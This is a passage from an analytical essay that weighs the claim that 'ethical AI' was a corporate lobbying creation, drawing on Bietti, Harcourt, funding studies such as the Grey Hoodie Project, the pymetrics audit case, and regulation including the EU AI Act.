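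Other sources give the 2017 date some support. *Looking Back, Looking Ahead*, a column on ethics and AI, says that for much of the last century ethical concerns about AI were mostly limited to writers of fiction. That overlooks Wiener and Weizenbaum, but most AI researchers did pay such concerns little attention. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Ethics of AI and the Moral Responsibility of Philosophers*, an organiser of a 2016 seminar on ethics at a major AI conference in New York recalls a keen but modest turnout. Eighteen months later, a two-day meeting on the same subject in New Orleans filled a very large hall, with standing room only. Green lists three university initiatives that began in 2017, at New York University, at Princeton, and jointly at MIT and Harvard. He also cites a crowdsourced list of more than 300 technology ethics courses, but notes that some universities had taught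 computing ethics for many years.

It is therefore false that the questions and the scholarship "barely existed", though the phrase is a forgivable exaggeration of how small the field was. If Ochigame meant only the well-funded enterprise called "ethical AI", the date is roughly right.

### Whether a lobby conjured it

The second claim is weaker, even on the narrow reading. A lobby could have conjured "ethical AI" only if the companies had created the demand for it as well as supplying the money, and several other things were creating demand at the time. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* recalls that in 2015 Google's photo app labelled a picture of a Black couple as gorillas, and that in 2016 Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a widely read book on the harm algorithms do. Green recounts that the news organisation ProPublica reported, also in 2016, that a risk assessment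 tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The Philosophers' Magazine attributes some of the interest to warnings by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AI might endanger humanity.

AI Myths called Ochigame's article inflammatory, but its own explanation for the boom in ethical principles is similar. It suggests that the enthusiasm and funding may have coincided with a fear of regulation. This claim is easier to defend than Ochigame's, because companies can exploit a public worry they did not invent.

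Corporate AI ethics also began before 2017. Public Seminar (2024) describes the ethics board that DeepMind's founders required of Google when it bought their company, a sale that Ochigame dated to 2014. Because the pressure came from the sellers, the board is a poor example of a lobby creating the field. It is a rather good example of what Ochigame disliked about the field, though, because Public Seminar adds that Google was already using personal data to target advertising, its main business, and that the board would probably not have discussed whether this was ethical.

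The evidence supports a weaker claim than the essay's: from about 2016, large companies helped turn scattered scholarship and real public anger into a well-funded field, and favoured the parts of it they could accept. This weaker claim leaves Ochigame's main argument about regulation intact, but it doesn't support the suggestion that scholars who join the field have entered something the companies invented.

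### Bietti on ethics bashing

A related objection concerns ethics itself more than the people who study it. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued that the condemnation of ethics washing had produced an opposite error. She called it ethics bashing, the dismissal of ethics and moral philosophy as such because companies misuse them. She was not answering Ochigame, since her first version is dated 1 December 2019, nineteen days before the essay appeared. A longer version, in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites the essay three times, always as evidence that industry shapes research and debate and never as an example of ethics bashing.

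The longer version describes three mistakes. The first is to treat law as a separate and superior alternative to ethics. Bietti attributed this to Paul Nemitz, who asked which challenges of AI can safely be left to ethics and which need enforceable, democratically made rules. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, she replied that people cannot write, interpret or apply a law without moral commitments, so nobody can choose law instead of ethics. The second is to confuse moral inquiry with the self-interested politics of a company's ethics board. The third is to set ethics against social justice, as if a serious ethics could ignore inequality.

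Some of the people Bietti criticizes are less dismissive of ethics than she suggests. Nemitz's question still leaves a role for ethics, and wanting binding rules for the most dangerous uses of AI does not mean dismissing moral philosophy. Her other example, the human rights expert Philip Alston, joked at a 2018 AI Now conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". She also cites an article by Green, who edited the issue, among the sources for the confusion of ethics with politics.

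Bietti thought ethics bashing resembles ethics washing because both treat ethics only as a means to an end. A company uses ethical language to protect its reputation. A critic sees this, concludes that ethical language has no other use, and rejects it. The critic has then accepted the company's idea of ethics. Bietti wanted both to recognise that moral inquiry also has intrinsic value, as a way for people to examine and revise their beliefs.

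Surveillance is her clearest example of what moral philosophy can still do. Suppose that three people all think mass data collection is wrong:

- The first objects that people who feel watched censor themselves and develop less freely. This person might accept personalised services that help people pursue worthwhile goals, if everyone benefits equally.
- The second objects to harms such as discrimination, and might be satisfied with rules that reduce them.
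- The third thinks that covert or unequal surveillance denies people respect, and may want to ban it altogether or allow only a bare minimum.

The three may not have noticed that their disagreement about policy comes from a disagreement about what is wrong. Ochigame's distinction between moderate and restrictive regulation also depends on reasoning about what is wrong. For example, someone who thinks misidentification is the only thing wrong with facial recognition has no reason to prefer a ban to a test for bias.

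Bietti then used moral philosophy to criticize the companies and reached conclusions very close to Ochigame's. She argued that ethics work inside a company does little for society because managers decide what it may change. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition after the protests over George Floyd's death, not because its internal ethics process had recommended it. Such work also loses much of its intrinsic value when the employer limits the questions. An in-house philosopher who may ask whether a face-recognition algorithm works equally well on Black faces, but not whether police should use it, cannot follow the argument to its conclusion. Apple had barred its own philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances.

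Bietti's last argument applies even to ethics work that does some good. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who rule on disputed posts, may make decisions about content fairer and more open. But it directs attention to individual posts, while Facebook still designs the algorithm that chooses what users see. The public may conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem and stop imagining other solutions. Bietti cited Ochigame for this point. She wanted ethical work on technology to move outside the companies and stop depending mainly on their money.

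Ochigame's essay is mostly not ethics bashing. Ochigame objects that the Pentagon's principles closed off "important possibilities for moral deliberation", which implies that such deliberation has value. The essay's closing demand for legal restrictions is itself a moral claim. Ochigame comes closest to the first mistake Bietti describes in holding that deliberation will remain secondary to profit until those restrictions exist. But legislators need moral deliberation to decide which uses of a technology to forbid, so it has to come before the law.

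Bietti's position has difficulties too. She wrote that any meaningful ethics must include concern for structural inequality and "capitalist extraction", and that anything less is an empty exercise. By that standard, the companies' ethics fails by definition, but so does the ethics of many respectable philosophers who care about neither. An opponent of ethics boards could also accept everything she says about moral philosophy and still conclude that a company gains more from the word "ethics" than its critics do.

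### Sweeping charges and "us-washing"

Her argument applies more strongly to other critics than to Ochigame. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, holds that algorithmic fairness and value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, cannot at present be more than "cargo cult ethics and ethics washing". But ProPublica measured fairness, by comparing error rates between racial groups, and used the result to criticize a product. Because Tafani's charge covers every use of such methods, it puts ProPublica's analysis in the same category as a company's publicity. Biopolitical Philosophy, the blog that borrowed Herzog's definition of ethics washing, calls it "naïve, and in fact ridiculous" to credit "techno-capitalists" with a legitimate interest in ethics, and describes AI ethicists as recruits to a "propaganda mill". Ochigame was more generous than this, at least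 to Cynthia Dwork.

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher and interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, worries that charges of ethics washing can also hide the critics' own faults. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), he called his disdain for ethics washing justified but warned against picturing "big bad AI" facing innocent human beings. He coined "us-washing" for criticism of AI that makes the critics look better than they are, and compared it to scapegoating, in which a community loads its faults onto an animal and comes out feeling clean.

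Harcourt's example is a notice he once saw taped to the back of a cash register at a railway station, telling staff to smile when giving change. An employer who orders staff to smile is already using them as instruments of customer satisfaction, so it is unsurprising that people went on to build chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved. Harcourt also held customers responsible because they like to be gratified, and he thought that blaming only greedy producers would be another case of us-washing.

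Harcourt did not mention Ochigame, but the bail dispute shows both the use and the limit of Harcourt's idea. Banning risk assessment software would leave in place the policing that skews its data. But the "we" who share responsibility for a culture are not all equally responsible for a lobbying campaign. A defendant jailed because of a risk score did not design the tool, buy it or vote for it, and the Partnership's member companies had more say over the proposed standards than the public did.

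### Two senses of "tech ethics"

In the 2025 paper *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti sorts the field by what each kind of work tries to do, and argues that critics often fault one kind for missing the goals of another. What Ratti calls "ethics in AI" concerns how to build a system so that its data, training and model reflect certain values. It includes the software that companies released to search for bias. "Ethics and AI" involves comparing what a system does, and what people use it for, with commitments they already hold, such as human rights. This work needs little technical knowledge and can end in a prohibition, as in Ratti's example of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses as unacceptable. Ochigame's argument against risk assessment tools fits this second kind, so Ochigame was using the methods of one part of AI ethics to attack another.

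Green explained the quarrel over the essay similarly, concluding that the two sides were using "tech ethics" in different senses. The broad sense includes everyone who thinks critically about the moral effects of technology, including people who oppose the companies. The narrow sense covers only the codes, boards and principles that companies and their partners promote. Darling, Epstein and Sinders defended the field in the broad sense, while those who welcomed the essay meant the narrow one, so both could be right.

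Green did not think better definitions would end the dispute, because he saw the main disagreement as one over what ethics involves "and who gets to define it". Companies also gain from the confusion, because a list of corporate principles sounds weightier when it and Weizenbaum's book are both called ethics.

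## Where the two sides part, and the evidence

Even if Ochigame's supporters and critics agreed on what "tech ethics" means, they could still disagree about three factual questions: whether company funding changes what ethics researchers conclude, whether ethics work inside the industry restrains companies, and whether talk of ethics delayed legislation.

### Company money and researchers' conclusions

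*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known count of researchers' ties to technology companies. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to find scientists willing to testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student in computer science at Toronto, and his brother Moustafa, of Harvard Medical School, listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They counted a professor as having a funding tie if he or she had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They relied on professors' own websites and recorded "unknown" when these gave too little information. They classed professors as ethics faculty if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015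 and April 2020.

Forty-nine professors qualified. Nineteen had a tie, 14 had none and 16 were unknown, so the much-quoted figure of 58% is 19 out of the 33 whose status was known. The true share in these departments could be from 39%, if none of the unknowns had a tie, to 71%, if all of them did. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that a majority "are looking to Big Tech for money", which is too strong, because a single award from decades ago would count as a tie. On a broader measure, which adds graduate funding and any past job at one of the companies, 32 out of 33 had a tie. Mohamed Abdalla would also have had one on this measure, because he had been an intern at Google.

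The comparison groups matter more than the headline figure. The share was also 58% among all AI professors in the four departments, and 52% among all computer science professors. These figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. The companies funded computer science at elite universities, and some recipients wrote about ethics. The sample also leaves out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who do much of the work in AI ethics.

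Others tend to leave out these limits when they cite the numbers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses the broader measure to say that a "large majority" of academic computer science faculty have had company money or jobs. The brothers found such a tie for 84% of professors with known histories, but the professors with ties made up only 47% of everyone on their list.

A count of ties cannot show that money changed professors' findings, because it doesn't record what they found. Companies may have changed the minds of professors they paid, or they may have picked professors who already agreed with them, as Cath suspected from her own experience. Or perhaps successful researchers attract grants from everyone. Any of these could produce the 58% figure. To tell them apart, somebody would have to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

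Abdalla and Abdalla argued by analogy with the tobacco industry instead. By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers in charge refused any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. So the council could distort a field by choosing which questions to fund, even if every paper was written honestly. Outsiders learned the council's motives only when lawsuits made its internal documents public.

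The paper divided its readers. According to the New Statesman, academics at another conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". That is unfair to the published version, in which the brothers write that they cannot prove intent and that incentives can distort research even without intent. But they also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Mohamed Abdalla went further and made a claim about intent in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020). He said leaks showed that companies treated much AI ethics research as a way to delay or prevent legislation, but added that the problem was systemic and that he did not question researchers' integrity.

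Medical researchers have made the comparison missing here. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite reviews of drug trials in which company sponsorship was associated with results that favoured the sponsor. Some studies found more favourable results as the company's share of the funding rose. The trials could still be methodologically rigorous, because the skew came from selective publication, interpretation and other choices. This is good evidence that sponsors can bias a body of research, but the size of the effect may not carry over to AI ethics, because much of that field lacks the measurable outcomes of a drug trial.

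Young and colleagues' main case is *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit of hiring software by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues. It was published in 2021 by FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency whose sponsors Ochigame listed. The software, made by pymetrics, scores job applicants by how closely their answers to a set of tasks resemble those of an employer's successful staff. US guidelines treat a hiring procedure as suspect if any group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women must pass too. The software met this standard. According to *Algorithm Audits*, an account of the work on Wilson's website, the auditors mainly checked whether the source code applied the rule as pymetrics claimed.

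The company, pymetrics, funded the auditors and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including its chief executive. Wilson, the lead auditor, sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. The reviewers did not see the authors' names and may not have known about the funding. Afterwards pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited".

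The auditors disclosed the arrangement in print and said that the company had not altered their methods or results. Young and colleagues concede that a differently funded team might have reached the same conclusion, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They can't prove this, although selective publication is a familiar cause of bias in medicine. They also disclose a social relationship with the founder of a pymetrics competitor. The case is better evidence that funding affects which questions get asked than that it changes the findings. The audit could establish that the software met the four-fifths rule, but not whether resembling current staff is a fair reason to hire someone, and pymetrics had little reason to pay for an answer to that.

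Researchers could directly test whether company funding influences the conclusions of AI papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares company-funded papers with others and finds that the funded ones are more insular and cite more recent work. These findings concern citations, but the data are public, so researchers could sort the same papers by whether their conclusions suit the funder. To test for influence on audits, companies and auditors could agree to publish the result before anyone knows what it is. Both tests need researchers to disclose their funding. The Abdallas wanted to make this disclosure compulsory, and FAccT began asking for it in more detail in 2022.

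### Ethics work inside the industry

Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI in 2020 is the clearest testimony that an industry body failed to restrain its members. Access Now found no change in the companies' attitudes and complained that the Partnership had not encouraged them to consult civil society "on a systematic basis" (quoted in Abdalla and Abdalla). A former member can judge how often the companies consulted it, but is less likely to know whether one of them quietly dropped a project. Asked about ethics washing in VentureBeat's *What big tech and big tobacco research funding have in common*, the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said that changing the behaviour of large companies takes time. That is reasonable, but her answer sets no date by which the effort could be judged a failure.

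The Partnership's defenders can point to its April 2019 report on risk assessment tools, parts of which are stronger than the mild draft that the Media Lab researchers described would suggest. The first of its ten requirements is that a tool's training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. By the researchers' argument about arrest records, a court that took this requirement literally would have trouble using any existing tool. The Partnership also wanted designs and training data to be open to outside criticism, and courts and counties to audit the tools after adopting them.

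The final report was therefore probably tougher than the draft, and internal criticism probably helped. The complaint that the Partnership treated a political matter as a technical one still holds, since better data would in principle satisfy the first requirement. Even a very tough report on bail software would be weak evidence that the Partnership could restrain its members, because the major ones did not sell it. A call to stop police use of facial recognition, which Amazon was selling at the time, would have been a harder test of that.

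Ethics staff inside companies do deal with their employers' own products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their colleagues were mostly friendly, and one interviewee recalled people saying, "I'm happy to help you." The obstacles lay elsewhere:

- Power in the companies centred on product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch could go unaddressed.
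- Companies rewarded staff for results they could count, and it is hard to count harm that did not happen.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships on which ethics staff, who lacked formal authority, depended.

Those who pressed a concern anyway took a personal risk, which was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Ali and colleagues describe the situation as decoupling, a term from organisational theory for when an organisation's stated policies, daily practices and outcomes don't match. On this account, a company can fall short of its principles even when most people in it are sincere, so bad outcomes don't prove bad intentions, and a company can't answer a charge of ethics washing by pointing to its honest intentions.

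The study has a selection problem. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People who had seen the worst conduct may have been the least free to talk, and contented staff may have had less reason to. One of the four authors worked at Google Research, though the findings are unflattering to the industry. Interviews about obstacles also don't show how often ethics staff overcame them. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented, but that figure could include an auditor who had one recommendation rejected and ten adopted.

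*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the January 2026 case study, examines what OpenAI told the public in 424 articles on its website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. It combines counts of words related to ethics, safety and similar concepts with a reading of the relevant passages, since counts alone can mislead. Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, and the word came from his previous job title at Uber. In 2024 "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times on the website, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Research publications used ethical vocabulary more often, in 31 of 180 cases. The yearly totals do not adjust for how much the company published, but that could not explain a gap this large within a single year.

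The study discusses these results in connection with ethics washing, but a company that rarely mentions ethics is an odd example of it. Perhaps talk of "safety" now serves the same purpose. The word may also refer to real tests and real decisions to hold a product back, and researchers cannot distinguish these uses by counting words. They would need records of how often an ethics team or an industry body recommended changing or stopping a product, and what the company then did. Companies hold those records, and the non-disclosure agreements that kept people from talking to Ali and colleagues suggest that outsiders will not see them soon.

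### Laws since the essay

California's voters rejected S.B. 10 before it took effect. The bail industry's referendum put the law on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 25, and about 56% voted against it. As Ochigame would have wanted, the vote stopped the state from requiring risk assessment software in every county, but it also preserved cash bail, under which people stay in jail because they cannot pay. The bail industry had no stake in AI ethics, so it is hard to credit or blame talk of ethics for the result. Counties could still use the tools, but a separate 2019 law, S.B. 36, required agencies that did so to validate them at least every three years, which is a moderate regulation in Ochigame's sense.

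Local bans on facial recognition spread to Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020 and to Minneapolis in 2021. New Orleans restricted police use in 2020 but relaxed the rule in 2022 for investigations of violent crime. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

Microsoft had lobbied for less restrictive legislation in Washington state, where a 2020 law allowed public agencies to use facial recognition if they published reports on it and made it available for independent tests of accuracy and bias. The law's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft. The law fits well with Ochigame's account of what companies want. But the city bans show that such lobbying, and the ethics talk that went with it, did not prevent restrictive laws everywhere.

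Both sides can cite the European Union as evidence. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years after its expert group had put off discussing legislation, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act bans social scoring and restricts live facial identification by police in public places, so two of the red lines Metzinger had wanted in the guidelines became law in some form. It exempts military uses, including autonomous weapons. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

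Formal powers do not guarantee that anyone will use them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write that the European Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully come into force. They also cite a complaint that successive drafts of a code of practice under the Act weakened human rights protections until they became optional.

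To map such influence more systematically, they listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, disregard for existing law and ethics washing, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from the months around the EU negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The other 25 came from articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. The team found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate or evasions of existing law.

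The arguments that accompanied these tactics are more relevant to Ochigame's essay. In 16 articles someone argued that regulation stifles innovation, and in 15 someone complained of red tape. Arguments for self-regulation were among the rarer ones. If the sample is representative, companies and sympathetic officials in those years mostly opposed rules openly, in the name of innovation and national competition, and had less need for voluntary principles. That would be a change from the tactics Ochigame described in 2019, though nobody has coded news from 2018 in the same way to check.

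The sample may not be representative. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but in only 3% of the Reuters stories, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. The coding also required much judgement. Two annotators coded each article, and before discussing their disagreements they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. Birhane's lab receives money from the Omidyar Group, whose founder also helped pay for the MIT-Harvard fund and The Intercept.

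The AI Act also cannot show whether ethics talk caused delay. To know that, we would have to compare the date the law passed with the date it would have passed if companies had never promoted ethics, and nobody can observe the second date. Perhaps the EU would have legislated two years earlier without the guidelines, or perhaps no parliament would have acted sooner anyway. The guidelines may even have saved time, since the Act's preamble refers to them and legislators could build on their concepts. The same Act could have resulted in each case. If the EU had passed no law, that would not have proved that ethics talk caused delay either, because legislatures fail to act for many reasons.

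Documents could settle more of the dispute than dates can. A company memo that presented an ethics programme as a way to delay a particular bill would be strong evidence, as would a legislator's testimony that they dropped a bill because companies promised to follow principles. The tobacco lawsuits produced internal records of this kind. Ochigame's emails are the nearest equivalent so far, but they concern an attempt to influence how California carried out a law it had already passed.
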